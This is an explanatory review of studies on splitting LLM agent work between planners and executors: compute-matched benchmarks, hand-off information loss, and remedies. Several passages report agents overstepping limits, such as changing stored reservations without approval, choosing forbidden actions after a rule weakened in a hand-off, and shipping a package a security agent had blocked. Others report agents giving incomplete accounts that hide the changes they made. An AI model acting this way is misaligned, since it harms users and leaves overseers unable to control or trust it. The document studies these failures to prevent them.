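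Anthropic's explanation is that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both were the same underlying model. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion purchase months in advance, neither agent saw a problem. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A separate context could have kept a persuasive customer's messages away from the manager, but it couldn't give the manager knowledge or judgement that the model lacked. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Copies of one model similarly drifted towards a characteristic style in Ko and Geiping's debates.

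Another added agent, Clothius, worked better. It designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls, and many of its products made a good profit. Anthropic thinks it succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. But Clothius also had its own design tools, and it took over a product line rather than the planning or execution of Claudius's work. Its success is therefore better evidence for dividing a business by product type than for separating deliberation from action.

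The project can't show how much either agent contributed, because Anthropic changed many other things during the same period:

- It replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5.
- It rewrote Claudius's instructions and later gave both Claudius and the manager firmer prompts.
- It added a customer database, a web browser, payment links, reminders and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost.
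- It required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.
- It opened shops in New York and London and added a second machine in San Francisco.
- Its partner, Andon Labs, bought a laser engraver, which made some of the merchandise more profitable.

Many of the employees who were Claudius's customers also grew tired of pressing it for discounts. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. The checks raised Claudius's prices and lengthened its promised delivery times, but made both more realistic. They added deliberation before each offer without a second agent. The engineer could do the same by making the agent run a test before it edits the booking software.

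## Comparisons with equal compute

Running a test before each edit and adding a second agent both use extra tokens. Gains from the extra computation can be mistaken for a benefit of dividing the roles, so several studies have tried to compare divided and undivided roles on the same budget. They reached different conclusions, partly because they defined the budget differently.

### Where the extra tokens go

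In a divided system, the agents use tokens to write and read each other's plans and reports. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, built a customer-service system in which one agent plans and another operates the database. Any turn that uses a tool takes at least two model calls in this system, compared with one for a single agent.

Extra tokens can raise a score without any division of roles. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. It got 64.3% right with one attempt per question and 68.7% with a majority vote over ten attempts. If a planner and an executor together beat a single attempt by four points, the gain might therefore come only from the extra computation.

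Equalising the tokens is hard because a model both reads and writes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single agent needs 20 calls to repair the booking fault and that each call adds 2,000 tokens to its context. The agent rereads the whole history on every call, for a total of 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 40,000 = 420,000 tokens. If a planner instead gives half the work to each of two executors with fresh contexts, each executor makes ten calls and reads 110,000 tokens. The planner reads another 10,000, which brings the total to 230,000. But the plan and the reports raise the number of tokens written from 4,000 to 6,000. The divided system therefore uses 50% more tokens if the engineer counts only those written, but 44% fewer if both kinds are counted.

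In a pilot by Yang and Shi, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so counting only written tokens, rather than both, can change which arrangement appears to use less compute.

### The data processing argument

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as a divided system with the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning. The argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory.

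Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, including its reasoning so far, and M the messages that the agents in a divided system make from C. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains for a reader of C. The difference between them is the mutual information, I(Y; C), which measures how much C reveals about the answer. The inequality is

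I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

A message made from a context can't contain more information about the answer than the context does.

Suppose the booking fault has two equally likely causes, so H(Y) is 1 bit. A test log in C identifies the cause, so I(Y; C) is also 1 bit. The planner reads the log and names the right cause 90% of the time. An executor that sees only the planner's message still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so I(Y; M) is 0.53 bits. It can identify the cause at most 90% of the time, while a perfect reader of the log would always be right.

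Anyone who has C can write M from it and then apply whatever rule the executor would have applied. The lowest possible error rate for a reader of C is therefore no higher than that for a reader of M.

This holds only if the single agent makes perfect use of its context, and real models don't. Let C̃ be what the agent can effectively use. Under the inequality, M can't be better than C, but it can be better than C̃. If the log is buried among thirty other tool results and the single agent misreads the cause 20% of the time, C̃ contains only 0.28 bits of information about the answer. A planner that reads only the log and is right 90% of the time then gives the executor more accurate information.

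The argument has two other gaps. The inequality has no term for tokens, so it can't show how well a real model does on a fixed token budget. A single agent might need a lot of reasoning to extract from C what a good message states in one line. The inequality also assumes that the messages come only from C. If an executor runs a test that the single agent never ran, its report contains new information. The argument therefore applies better to questions that a model answers by reasoning alone than to software repairs.

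Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, turned the same idea into a trade-off. In the notation above, with Y now standing for the result the next agent has to produce, the gain from passing on a message instead of the full context is

H(C | M) − βΔ, where Δ = I(Y; C) − I(Y; M).

H(C | M) is the amount of context the message leaves out, Δ is the useful information it loses, and β is larger for more capable models. Strong models gain less from a short message because they can already find what they need in a cluttered context. In 18 comparisons on five benchmarks, dividing the work between agents helped most when the messages kept nearly everything the next agent needed, especially with weaker models. But the formula counts all omitted text as a benefit, even harmless text, so a positive value doesn't guarantee that the divided system will solve more tasks.

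### Tests with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela tested four models on two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require combining several facts. The models had no tools. The divided system most like a planner and an executor was a sequential one: a planner split the question into steps, a chain of workers each received an equal share of the thinking budget, and another call assembled the answer. Another system had two copies of the model debate. The table shows average accuracy over the four models and both sets of questions:

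| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The models often used far fewer thinking tokens than the limit allowed. On MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000, Qwen3-30B used an average of 1,462 thinking tokens as a single agent and 4,465 in a debate, but the single agent was more accurate, scoring 27.1% against 24.4%. The fairest comparison for Qwen is at the 1,000-token limit, where the single agent used 916 tokens and scored 26.0%, while the sequential system used 907 and scored 22.9%.

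The single agent didn't always score higher. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate reached 45.8% at the highest limit, while the better of two single-agent prompts reached 43.6%. In a separate test without a limit, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% in the sequential system.

The Gemini results are also the hardest to interpret, because Gemini follows the requested token budget only approximately. When Tran and Kiela requested 100 tokens on FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported use was 84 tokens as a single agent, with a score of 36.8%, and 281 tokens in the sequential system, with a score of 65.4%. Such cases explain much of the divided systems' lead in the table's first row, where excluding the two Gemini models shrinks the sequential system's lead from 7.4 points to 2.1.

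The reported token counts may not be reliable either. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent was 1,687 thinking tokens, but its visible reasoning came to about 359. Tran and Kiela suspect that the count includes reasoning the model doesn't show. For Gemini, they could equalise the requested budget but not the computation the model performed.

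They then tested what happens when a single agent can't use its context well. They let Qwen3-30B reason about MuSiQue questions with a limit of 1,000 tokens, and damaged the reasoning before the model wrote its answer:

| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% replaced with random tokens | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% replaced with random tokens | 23.1% | 22.3% |
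| 70% replaced with random tokens | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The sequential system led by more than a point only when 70% of the reasoning was random or masked, though it was also 0.3 points ahead when half of the reasoning was deleted. The damage applied to each call's reasoning but not to the messages between workers, which gave the sequential system an advantage because its later workers still received undamaged messages. Irrelevant sentences, the closest match to the old test logs in a coding agent's context, left the single agent ahead. But thirty sentences are far less clutter than an agent accumulates over hundreds of tool calls.

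### 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, on tasks that require tools. The latest version of their study covers six benchmarks and 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of five architectures. One architecture is a single agent, and the other four use several. In the independent architecture, the agents work without communicating and a program joins their outputs. In the decentralised one, they debate as equals. In the centralised one, an orchestrator divides the task among the other agents and checks their results. The hybrid architecture is the centralised one with direct messages between those other agents.

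The centralised architecture is the most like a planner with executors, though its sub-agents work in parallel and reason about their own parts of the task.

The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when several agents replaced it:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised | Range of all four multi-agent designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% to +81% |
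| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% to +9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repairs) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70% to −39% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% to +6% |

The 80.8% gain is relative, from 34.9% to 63.1%. Questions about a company divide easily because one agent can read regulatory news while another searches the company's filings. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, such as looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. The centralised system assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

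Most of the gain in financial analysis doesn't seem to require a planner. Independent agents that had no orchestrator and didn't communicate improved on the single agent by 57%. Searching more widely probably helped more than separating deliberation from action.

It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues report matching the maximum number of iterations and the total reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per trial. But they also report that the centralised system took 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for the single agent, and achieved less than a third as much success per 1,000 tokens. Overall success was almost the same, at 46.3% and 46.6%, so the success-per-token figures imply that the centralised system used about three times as many tokens.

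Kim and colleagues also varied the strength of the models within a system on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralised systems did better with strong sub-agents than with a strong orchestrator. In Wu and colleagues' study of web agents, by contrast, success rose fastest with the planner's size. The sub-agents in the centralised systems did much of the reasoning themselves, which may be why their ability mattered more.

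### How reliable is the 45% threshold?

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. It explains 37.3% of the variation in success across configurations held out of the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A formula with only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents explains 36.0%, so the measures of coordination add little. The full formula is better at ranking architectures than at predicting scores, and it picked the best of the five architectures for 87% of held-out configurations.

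One of those measures is error amplification. Errors grew an estimated 17.2-fold in independent systems and 4.4-fold in centralised ones, based on the agents' logs. These figures reflect extra work caused by coordination failures, but the rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. In the formula, error amplification had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Only its combination with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.022).

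The best-known result is a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. It comes from two terms of the formula, which together amount to

(0.040 − 0.236P) × (a measure of the number of agents),

where P is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the average. The expression changes sign at P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

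This threshold is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the figure 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and varying that figure alone within the interval would move the threshold from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The figure 0.236 is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for results from the same benchmark being related. Kim and colleagues still call the saturation effect their most robust finding because the single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor after this adjustment, but that only shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for several.

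In the table, the centralised system did worse than the single agent on all three benchmarks where the single agent averaged above 45%. On the three where it averaged below 45%, the centralised system did much better on one, barely better on another and worse on the third. A high single-agent score therefore seems to be a stronger reason against dividing the work than a low score is for it.

Yang and Shi tested the rule on simulated customer-service conversations about flights, shopping and phone faults. Their divided system had an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, a database agent that carried out its instructions, and an adviser on company policy. All three shared one budget of output tokens, which the researchers based on the single agent's use. Across 12 combinations of model and subject, the divided system scored an average of 28 points lower than the single agent,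 with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 44. In the two combinations where the rule predicted a benefit, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, it at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

This system is much closer to a planner and an executor than most of the others, but it had a serious flaw. The orchestrator never saw the tool descriptions, and when ordered to change data, the database agent failed to carry out the order exactly as written about three quarters of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. In one combination near the 45% threshold, using a different model to simulate the customer also turned a tie into a 10-point lead for the divided system. The study is good evidence against this design but weaker evidence against planners and executors in general.

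### Results that favour several agents

Wunderlich and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about multi-agent systems. They compared majority vote with debate and with a mixture of agents. In a mixture of agents, several copies of a model propose answers, other copies read and improve them, and a last copy writes the final answer. They measured the budget by estimated running time, including the time to move the model's weights through memory. With up to about 20 times the computation of a single attempt, the best majority vote scored 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture 71.4%.

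Each score has an uncertainty of about three points, though the comparison is somewhat more precise because all the methods answered the same questions. More importantly, every copy worked on the whole question, and none planned for another to act. The gain therefore came from comparing and revising answers, which a single agent with a larger budget could also do.

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared six multi-agent workflows with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1. Only EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts, scored higher overall than the single agent, 79.7% to 76.7%. It used 1.27 times as many tokens, and almost two thirds of its net gain came from one benchmark of reasoning puzzles. ChatEval used 4.34 times as many tokens as the single agent and scored 74.9%.

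The workflow closest to a planner and executors was Jarvis, in which a controller plans the task and other agents carry out its parts. Fu and colleagues also tested it on the web research and file-handling tasks of GAIA:

| Test | Single agent | Jarvis | Tokens per task, single agent | Tokens per task, Jarvis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten benchmarks, GPT-4.1 | 76.7% | 69.3% | 23,713 | 8,654 |
| GAIA, GPT-4.1 | 37.6% | 46.7% | 459,653 | 332,286 |
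| GAIA, Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 26.1% | 269,178 | 213,784 |

The second row is the best evidence for division in these studies. Jarvis solved 15 more of the 165 tasks with 28% fewer tokens, so extra tokens can't explain the result. However, the GAIA tests were single runs, and the advantage disappeared with Qwen3-32B. The step limits may also have favoured Jarvis, because each agent could take up to 15 main steps and a workflow could start several agents, while the single agent was limited to 15 steps in total.

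Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, tested a task that seems ideal for division. Models had to write a program and a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, which the proof checker Lean then verified. A sequential agent wrote both, read Lean's error messages and tried again. The divided system split the proof into separate goals, gave each to its own agent, and changed the program if an agent reported that a goal was impossible to prove. Because Lean checks every piece, a worker can't pass on a faulty proof unnoticed. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks:

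| Model | Verina: sequential | Verina: divided | Clever-Loom: sequential | Clever-Loom: divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 57.7 | 32.8 | 34.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3 | 51.9 | 59.6 | 41.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 57.8 |

Only Gemini 3 Pro did better with the divided system, and only by a point or two. The divided system could also make up to 1,024 model calls per problem, twice as many as the sequential agents. Its strength was using very large compute budgets. With GPT-5 on Clever-Loom, continuing an attempt was more useful than starting a second independent one for about 1,200 calls, compared with 22 for sequential agents. With Claude 4.5 Opus, the divided system also used 357 sub-agents to verify Heapsort, a difficult sorting algorithm that the researchers had first split into three parts by hand. The researchers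 don't report how a sequential agent would have done on the same parts.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies limited different things and gave the single agent different ways to use its budget:

| Study | What the researchers limited | How the single agent could use more |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | Thinking tokens | Reason for longer |
| Kim and colleagues | Iterations and reasoning tokens | Take more turns |
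| Yang and Shi | Tokens written | Continue the conversation |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Estimated running time | Vote over several answers or revise one |
| Fu and colleagues | Steps per agent | Take up to 15 main steps |
| Gloeckle and colleagues | Turns and number of agents | Retry after errors and start again |

Much of the conflict between Tran and Kiela's results and those of Wunderlich and colleagues comes from how well the single agent could use extra tokens. Most of the models in the first study had been trained to reason at length, so a single agent could use the extra tokens well. Llama 3.1, in the second study, had no such training, and revising its own answers made it less accurate than a single attempt. It therefore benefited more from having other copies propose and combine answers. Most current models reason at length, so the first study is more relevant to them.

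The definition of the budget matters most when agents use tools. A limit on written tokens includes a divided system's plans and reports but doesn't account for the rereading it avoids. Yang and Shi used such a limit, while Fu and colleagues also counted the tokens read, and found that Jarvis used fewer in total than the single agent. For an engineer who pays by the token, the best measure is probably the final bill, including any discount for text the model has already processed.

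The type of task matters too. Financial analysis and GAIA both involve gathering separate pieces of information, so several agents can work without waiting for one another. In a repair like the booking fault, each step depends on the last. The agent can't correct the date code until it has found the cause, or test the correction until it has made it. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark most like this repair, the centralised system solved 50.6% of the bugs and the single agent solved 52.2%. With only 20 bugs per configuration, that difference is too small to be evidence against dividing the work among agents, but the result gives the engineer no reason to divide it.

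None of these studies scored planning and execution separately. Separating the roles could therefore have reduced interference even where overall scores were equal, if passing messages between the roles hurt performance as much as the separation helped.

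## What is lost when the roles are divided

A planner and an executor can each do their job well and still fail at the task, because the executor receives only what the planner writes down. A hand-off can't contain more information about the task than the planner's context did (the data processing inequality), and it usually contains much less.

### One rule on its way to the executor

Suppose the engineer's request includes the rule "Never change a stored reservation without my approval." A single agent has this sentence in its context at every step. A divided system can lose the rule at several points.

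The planner may omit the rule as irrelevant if it attributes the fault to the date conversion, because no step of its plan then touches the reservations. If the executor later finds that the database holds the wrong dates, nothing in its context forbids rewriting them. The planner may also pass on a weaker version of the rule, such as "confirm data changes where practical". Even if the executor receives the full rule, it may assume that the planner has already obtained approval. Finally, the executor may report only that the dates are correct and the tests pass, without telling the planner that it changed reservations.

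*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how such rules weaken in the written hand-off. In each of 1,296 trials, a reviewing model had correctly noticed that an action lacked a required approval. Another model call then wrote the hand-off for an executor, which chose an action without seeing the full policy. In one example, the hand-off described a missing security review as a formality that could follow later, and the executor asked to send the restricted document.

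| Treatment of the rule in the hand-off | Rule weakened or lost | Executor chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed, with a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left for the next agent to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

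The researchers set up each condition to encourage a particular distortion, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary planner would weaken a rule. They also told the executor to treat caveats as non-blocking, which made forbidden actions more likely. But the reviewer noticed the problem every time, so a better reviewer could not have prevented these losses.

Small losses add up when a request has many constraints. If each of ten constraints is kept through a hand-off with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of keeping all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. After two hand-offs, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A 95% chance of keeping all ten through a single hand-off would require keeping each one about 99.5% of the time.

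In real systems, constraints are probably not lost independently. If the planner either copies the whole list or forgets it, all ten constraints survive one hand-off 95% of the time and two hand-offs 90% of the time. For most systems, the true figures should lie between these and the figures for independent losses.

### Summaries of summaries

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules to measure what survives a longer chain of hand-offs. An agent that knew nothing about the rules almost always failed, but a 300-character statement of them was enough for it to succeed. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight games in a row and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one game each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters.

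All six models learned less in the chain. The last agent did about as well as the single agent had after two and a half to four games. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a rule stated correctly in one note was still correct in the next 89% of the time. If ten independent constraints each survived at that rate, all ten would survive one hand-off only 31% of the time.

Liu then separated three possible causes. Some chains passed on the complete record of earlier games instead of a note. In others, the next agent still received only a short note, but its writer could read the complete record. The table shows how much each cause lowered the score, out of five, on the ten games where each model lost most:

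| Model | Summarising repeatedly | Summarising once | Changing the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.08 | 0.72 | −0.49 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.82 | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

Replacing the agent hurt performance little or not at all, and new agents running on GPT-6 Astra did slightly better than the one that had played throughout. For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Agents left observations that made no sense to them out of their notes, so later agents couldn't combine those observations with their own.

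These losses are larger than usual because they come from the ten games where each model lost most. Over all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.64 points and regained 0.39 of them when the writer could read the full record. The games also differ from the example of the engineer's rule, which the planner knows from the start and only has to copy. They are closer to communication in the other direction, where an executor reports on a fault that nobody understands yet and the planner bases each new plan on the last report.

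A plan also leaves out the reasoning that produced it. An OpenAI comparison gives a rough estimate of how much a single agent gains from keeping its reasoning. On Tau-Bench Retail, a test of customer-service agents, GPT-5's score rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when developers passed its earlier reasoning back to it after each tool call, so it didn't have to rebuild its plan each time. But the comparison also switched to a different programming interface, which may account for some of the gain. Liu's new agents did well with complete records of the earlier agents' screens and actions, without their reasoning. Reasoning may matter less when an agent has the full evidence behind it, which an executor with only a plan doesn't have.

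### How often hand-offs cause failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced MAST, the best-known classification of these failures. They developed its categories from records of 150 runs. Expert annotators applied the categories consistently, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The final dataset contains 1,642 labelled runs from seven multi-agent frameworks.

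Few of the failures fell into the categories closest to hand-off loss. Lost conversation history accounted for 2.8%, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9% and withholding information for 0.85%. Agents disobeyed their assigned role in another 1.5%, bringing the total to about 7%.

That estimate of hand-off loss is probably too low. If the planner omits the engineer's rule and the executor rewrites the reservations, an annotator might reasonably label the run as a failure to follow the task. The small share for disobeyed roles is more informative, because an agent that abandons its role usually leaves visible signs. However, all the models in the dataset are now old.

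*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When agents delegated tasks, constraints such as price limits and approval requirements were still frequently dropped, narrowed or broadened. Lead agents often submitted their work before the other agents had replied. The researchers found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

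These agents worked for different people or companies and kept private information from each other, so more information could be lost between them than between a planner and executor with one user. The study identifies which failures occur and shows that they persist in stronger models, but it does not estimate how common each one is.

### Stale plans and powerless executors

Even a complete plan can become wrong while the executor carries it out. For example, a colleague might correct the date conversion while the executor is still writing its first test. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) examined this problem with a system that checks whether the information behind a plan is still current before it acts. Another agent kept changing a requirement, and the executor could replan only once. Even when replanning took no time, the system blocked 1 of 30 actions at 0.25 changes per second, 3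 of 30 at 1 change per second and 5 of 30 at 2 changes per second.

Few booking systems change that fast, but language models can take minutes to replan. The important measure is the number of relevant changes that arrive during one round of planning. Checking just before acting doesn't fully solve the problem. In one case, an input changed after the last check but before the action took effect.

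Plan-and-Act reviews the plan after every step, as *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends. This keeps the plan current but is slow. *SyncPlan* (2026) instead uses a small detector to check whether changes in the environment have invalidated the plan. The system in *PreFlect* (2026) replans when progress stalls or a step becomes impossible. This trigger might not be enough for the booking fault, since an executor can edit the wrong code without getting stuck.

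The executor may also see that the plan is wrong but be unable to change it. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' software-release tasks, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK" but had no authority to stop the release, and the agent in charge shipped it anyway. Authority alone isn't enough, though. In another task, an escrow agent that controlled a payment noticed conflicting tracking numbers but held the money indefinitely instead of issuing a refund.

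After a failure, it can be hard to tell which agent was at fault. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed multi-agent runs often finish without an error message, and that model judges given the same output disagreed about the cause. If the reservations change without approval, the engineer needs the saved messages to see whether the planner omitted the rule or the executor ignored it.

### Cognition and Anthropic change their advice

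Two companies that build agents published apparently opposite advice in June 2025. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against dividing work among agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). Yan gave the example of one agent building the background for a copy of the game *Flappy Bird* while another builds the bird. Even if both agents receive the original request, the parts may not match, because each agent makes unstated decisions about the visual style. Yan therefore recommended sharing full records of the agents' work and using a single agent by default.

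The older coding tools Yan describes were closer to a planner and an executor. In 2024, a large model often described an edit in words, and a small model rewrote the file. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous instructions and made the wrong change. By 2025, it was more common for one model to decide on the edit and make it in a single action.

A day later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a system in which a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 planned the research and subagents running on Claude Sonnet 4 searched in parallel. It outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's own research test. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with four times for a single agent, and Anthropic attributed their success mainly to using enough tokens. It also warned that they were a poor fit for tasks with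 shared context or many dependencies, including most coding. The lead agent couldn't redirect its subagents while they worked, and vague instructions led some of them to repeat each other's searches.

The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest, and their later advice is closer still. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) estimates that several agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens to coordinate than to do the work. Anthropic now recommends dividing work by the context it needs, and advises against having different agents plan and implement the same feature.

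The same guide supports the idea of interference in one respect, by recommending separate agents when one agent would have to switch between conflicting modes, such as being empathetic with customers and critical of code. Anthropic gives no measurements for this, and evidently doesn't think planning and implementation conflict enough to justify the hand-off.

Cognition moved in the other direction. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that several agents can work well if only one of them makes changes. Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and works best without seeing Devin's earlier context. A smaller model can also consult a larger one, although Cognition's SWE-1.5 was not good enough at recognising when to ask.

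Larger divisions of work were harder to get right. Managing agents gave instructions that were too detailed given how little they knew about the code, and wrongly assumed that their subordinates could see the same information. Subordinates didn't pass on discoveries unless Cognition worked specifically on getting them to do so. Cognition was observing its own product without controlled comparisons, but its observations suggest that stronger models had not made hand-offs reliable by April 2026.

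### Remedies and their costs

The most complete remedy is to give the executor the planner's full record. Liu's results suggest that this can remove nearly all the loss, but it is expensive. If the planner has read 40,000 tokens and the executor makes ten calls, the executor reads an extra 400,000 tokens, before any discount for repeated text. It also fills the executor's context with everything the division was supposed to keep out, which makes the system nearly the same as one agent taking the roles in turn.

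A version that takes less compute stores the full record outside the executor's context and shows it only to the agent that writes the next hand-off. In Liu's study, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, each measured on the ten games where that model lost most. The executor's context stays short, but the agent writing the hand-off has to read a longer record each time.

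Shared files avoid some of the copying. Anthropic's subagents can save their results in files and send the lead agent only a reference, so details aren't lost as agents retell them. But an agent has to know that a file matters. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often reported documents as missing without asking the agent that had them. They mostly asked when the task said which agent had the documents. A plan should therefore name the files the executor needs, and somebody has to keep those files up to date.

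A structured plan can protect a rule without passing on everything else. Sun and colleagues repaired weakened hand-offs by restoring four details: that the agent must stop, what it needs before continuing, who can provide it, and what it may do meanwhile. For the booking fault, the entry could be:

- **Stop:** do not change stored reservations.
- **Needed:** approval for the exact change.
- **From:** the engineer.
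- **Meanwhile:** prepare and test the repair on a copy.

Restoring all four details lowered the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to 0%. Restoring everything except the instruction to stop lowered it to 7.0%, and the executor recognised the rule as binding only 40.6% of the time. The extra text is short, but the planner has to recognise each constraint before it can fill in the entry.

Structure helped much less in Liu's games. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57 when asked to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open, compared with 1.65 with an ordinary note. The agents had not yet worked out the rules, so they had little knowledge for the list to preserve, and a fixed structure can't supply what the planner doesn't know.

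Stating the reason for each step could help the executor notice when the step no longer applies. For example, an executor told to "correct the conversion, because the late-night test points to it" has grounds to stop if the conversion turns out to be right. Neither experiment tested this directly, and asking Liu's agents to record evidence and unexplained observations didn't improve their scores.

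The executor also needs a way to question the plan. When Sun and colleagues told the executor to check for visible authorisation before acting, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, even though the hand-offs were just as damaged. The next agent to read those hand-offs would still need to make the same check. Each question delays the work and may require another call to the planner.

An objection only helps if it can stop the action, so the program could pause the executor whenever it objects and resume only after the planner or the engineer answers. For a rule as important as the one about reservations, a read-only database account is safer still, because it works even if the rule has disappeared from every message. Most constraints, such as keeping a repair easy for other engineers to understand, have no such safeguard and depend on the hand-off.
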